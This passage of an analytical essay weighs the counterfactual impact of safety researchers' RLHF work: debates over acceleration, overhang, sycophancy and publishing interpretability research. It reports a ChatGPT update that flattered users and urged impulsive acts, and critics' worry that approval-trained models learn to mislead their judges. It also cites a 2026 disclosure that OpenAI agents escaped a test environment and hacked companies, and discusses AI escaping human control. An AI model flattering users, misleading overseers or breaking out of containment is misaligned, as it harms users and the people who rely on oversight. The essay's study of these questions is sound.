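The share due to RLHF should be easier to estimate, but the available comparisons are poor. Christiano had seen tests in which an OpenAI model trained with RLHF did only modestly better than an earlier one trained by imitation, but the two models may have differed in other ways. Performance on ordinary tasks is also a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle hostile users, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release it.

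Habryka's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically in public in early 2023. Microsoft had apparently not used RLHF, and Habryka considered the result unfit to sell. Another commenter thought the problem was poor supervised training rather than the lack of RLHF, because older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did.

Ngo points to OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. But the same people's preferences had shaped the smaller model's training, and Ngo concedes that this could account for much of the gain. He also assumes the larger model had supervised fine-tuning. If it was the original GPT-3, the comparison measures the value of the whole training procedure, including that fine-tuning,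 and does not test Christiano's claim.

### Whether somebody else would have done it

Christiano was sure that someone would eventually have developed RLHF. Habryka answered that, before ChatGPT, no laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. DeepMind had Sparrow by then, but Irving had also come from OpenAI. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's example. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued strongly against the work.

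These connections make it hard to learn anything from how quickly the laboratories adopted the method. They also expose a flaw in assessing each project separately. Suppose three connected teams can each develop a method a year before anyone else. If one team withdrew, the method would not be delayed, because the other two would continue, but together the three teams bring it forward by a year. A funder that supported all three could find that each grant looked harmless even though the programme had a large effect. This is another reason to assess whole programmes, as EPSRC's delegates suggested.

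Ngo's remedy is for researchers to choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group. One commenter doubted that this settles much, because things might also have gone badly if everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the laboratories.

Another critic told Christiano that the work on RLHF was neutral if other people would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they would not, because of its effect on capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even when it is inevitable, and that a harmful side effect still has to be compared with the benefits. Both replies are right, but if timing matters for the benefits, it matters for the harm too. A commenter on *What just happened?* called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to take credit for an earlier safety gain while dismissing the earlier capability gain as inevitable.

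Christiano conceded that starting early had helped less than he hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small models, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have worked on other things in the meantime and taken up RLHF when the models were ready.

### Whether weaker systems give people time to learn

The defence of RLHF rests partly on the fear of an overhang, a fear that also made Parikh of EA Funds unsure about slowing AI down. Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He would rather the first AI able to transform the economy cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room to multiply its spending suddenly.

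Suppose that with a late start, AI takes ten years to reach a level where researchers can study its dangers directly, and another six months to become able to escape human control. With an early start, the first stage takes eight years and the second takes one. Starting early removes 24 months of ordinary preparation and adds six months with the most informative systems. The argument for starting early therefore holds only if a month in the second stage is worth more than four in the first.

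Christiano would probably accept that ratio, since he expects researchers to do the great majority of effective safety work once they have systems close to posing a risk. Ngo disputes the assumption that the second stage gets longer. He says people who use the argument each choose something to speed up and assume that something else will hold AI back later. Safety researchers have defended faster progress in algorithms, investment and public understanding, which leaves little except the supply of chips to hold AI back, and the AI boom has also drawn enormous sums into chips. Ngo recalls hearing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, use the overhang argument in person before Ngo learned of Altman's plans to raise money for new chip factories.

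A defender in the comments replied that the argument concerns how fast AI progresses at a given level of capability, not the date when AI reaches it. The defender added that even if AI systems improve their own software, they will do so more slowly with fewer chips. Another commenter thought this self-improvement would probably coincide with the fastest growth in hardware, so attempts to use up the overhang were "approximately pessimally timed". The coming years may show whether the second commenter was right about hardware, but nobody will see how quickly AI would have advanced after a later start.

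### Whether RLHF solved a real safety problem

RLHF makes models better at following instructions and less likely to produce abusive text. Critics worry that it fixes only the faults human judges can see. A model trained to win judges' approval may learn to mislead them, and a company whose model seems well behaved has less reason to look for deeper faults.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This mild case supports the critics' prediction that training on approval can produce a model that seeks approval. It does not show that RLHF made models less safe overall, because a model trained without RLHF would have had other faults.

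Christiano replied that without RLHF, developers would have hidden the visible faults with cruder methods, and that researchers can still train models without it to study them. He also thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of such research, praised an early follow-up paper on summarising text because its authors realised that the method would fail if optimised too strongly and measured how much optimisation it could withstand.

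Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, defended the approach in reply to Ngo. Marks argued that researchers need to test a simple method first, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a complicated one adds anything. Marks also thinks current models could cause a lot of damage and mostly don't because they refrain from it. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but thought this was mostly luck.

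Even if RLHF deserves the credit, much of its safety benefit might have come about without safety researchers. One commenter observed that companies have their own reasons to fix problems their customers can see. By developing the fix early, safety researchers may have lost years they could have spent on problems nobody else would pay to solve. Ngo believes that RLHF never really led to the more principled methods it was supposed to, and that Anthropic instead had AI models do more and more of the judging.

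### Whether faster progress is harmful

All these estimates of acceleration matter only if earlier AI is worse. Many safety researchers think it is, because each month of delay gives them and governments more time to prepare. In 2026 some of the companies building the most advanced systems began to say something similar:

- In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated international agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) quotes its view that a slowdown would "likely be a good thing".
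- In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies. Altman later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.
- On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026) gives the number of signatories as 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

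None of this is an admission that earlier capability work was a mistake. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories of the July statement asked for the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Zvi, who endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that it does not call for a slower pace now. Somebody could sign it and still believe that RLHF was worth a few weeks of acceleration. But if governments can lengthen the dangerous stage directly, there is less reason to reach it sooner in the hope that it will then last longer.

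Others think capability work has been good on balance. One of Ngo's commenters argued that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so people who worry about it should help build it. On this view, the safety researchers who helped the leading laboratories also brought warnings about AI to people who would not otherwise have heard them. Another commenter expected secret research to continue even if commercial work halted, and thought greater capability was the most likely path to safety. Bostrom's argument for the fairly early arrival of powerful AI, described above, rests on the benefits to people now alive.

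A third view is that safety research needs capable models to study. Amodei gave this reason in 2019 for building larger language models at OpenAI, saying that the company wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. The argument has some merit, since nobody could have studied how chatbots flatter their users before chatbots existed. But it supports building a model for research more than releasing one to the public, and it was ChatGPT's release that drew in the investment. Ngo reports that Christiano himself opposed the push to scale up language models. In 2023 Christiano said that the involvement of safety-minded people in training such models was a bigger argument for negative impact than RLHF was.

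Ngo complains that people who promised to advance safety faster than capability did the reverse, and that others in the field were too reluctant to say so. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he does not trust anyone's reasoning, including his own, on so large a question.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

The induction-heads research, which the designers of H3 cited, led to a similar but smaller dispute. Worries on Twitter about H3 helped prompt a forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which argues that there is no general answer and that researchers should decide case by case, comparing how far a finding advances safety with how far it advances capability.

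One commenter saw no reason to be more cautious about interpretability than about any other work that a researcher strongly suspects will raise capabilities. Another disagreed, saying that anyone trying to build powerful AI as fast as possible would want to hire the best interpretability researchers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers some support for the second view. It credits work on attention with improving models, although much of that work was informal and did not use the field's more specialised methods.

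A contributor to the discussion in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* thought H3 should change few minds either way, because simpler networks with more computing power usually outperform clever new designs. The exceptions, which include attention and a few ways of keeping large networks stable during training, have been extremely important. If that pattern continues, most interpretability papers will do no harm through new designs but a rare one could do a great deal of harm, so a record of harmless papers would be weak evidence that the next one is safe.

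Keeping results private has drawbacks too. Other safety researchers cannot check or build on the results, which may become known anyway. Ngo says that a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, more than a year before it became common, but did not publicise it widely. Another researcher, who had urged the open research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about the same technique, now doubts that this made a difference and might not do it again.

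It is also hard for a funder to reward researchers for withholding ideas. Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague decided in 2023 not to write up several ideas for improving language models, says the group got almost no credit for this and for some time had trouble keeping staff and raising money. One commenter suggested that researchers publish a coded fingerprint of each withheld idea and reveal the idea once somebody else had published it, so that a funder could confirm who had it first. But a vague description proves little, though it is easy to record, and a convincing one takes a lot of work on an idea the researcher does not intend to use.

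### What further evidence could settle

Some of the disagreements about RLHF would yield to ordinary research, and others would survive even a complete record of what happened.

| Disagreement | Evidence that would help | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How much RLHF improved on imitation | Train one model both ways, then test both with ordinary and hostile users | How much the difference mattered to ChatGPT's popularity |
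| How soon others would have adopted RLHF | Internal plans at laboratories with no link to OpenAI's safety researchers | Whether OpenAI's example had influenced those plans |
| How much ChatGPT raised investment | Company budgets from just before and just after its release | What else would have set off the spending, and when |
| Whether RLHF helps control much stronger AI | Tests on models that know more than their human judges | Whether another approach would have worked better |

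A funder could easily run the first test, and it could remove one of the main differences between Christiano and Habryka. The second and third would require companies to open their records. No evidence could settle how to weigh people alive now against future generations, so two assessors who agreed on every date and dollar figure could still disagree about whether the impact was positive or negative.

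The assessors are also judging their own past decisions. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, in September 2026. In a comment on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Ngo wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself, to behave with little integrity. He wants researchers to state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say publicly when one proves false. Christiano's expectation that debate would work with small models was such a belief. If he had published it in 2017 with a model size and a date, a funder could have seen that the forecast was wrong and asked whether the next stage of the work still made sense.
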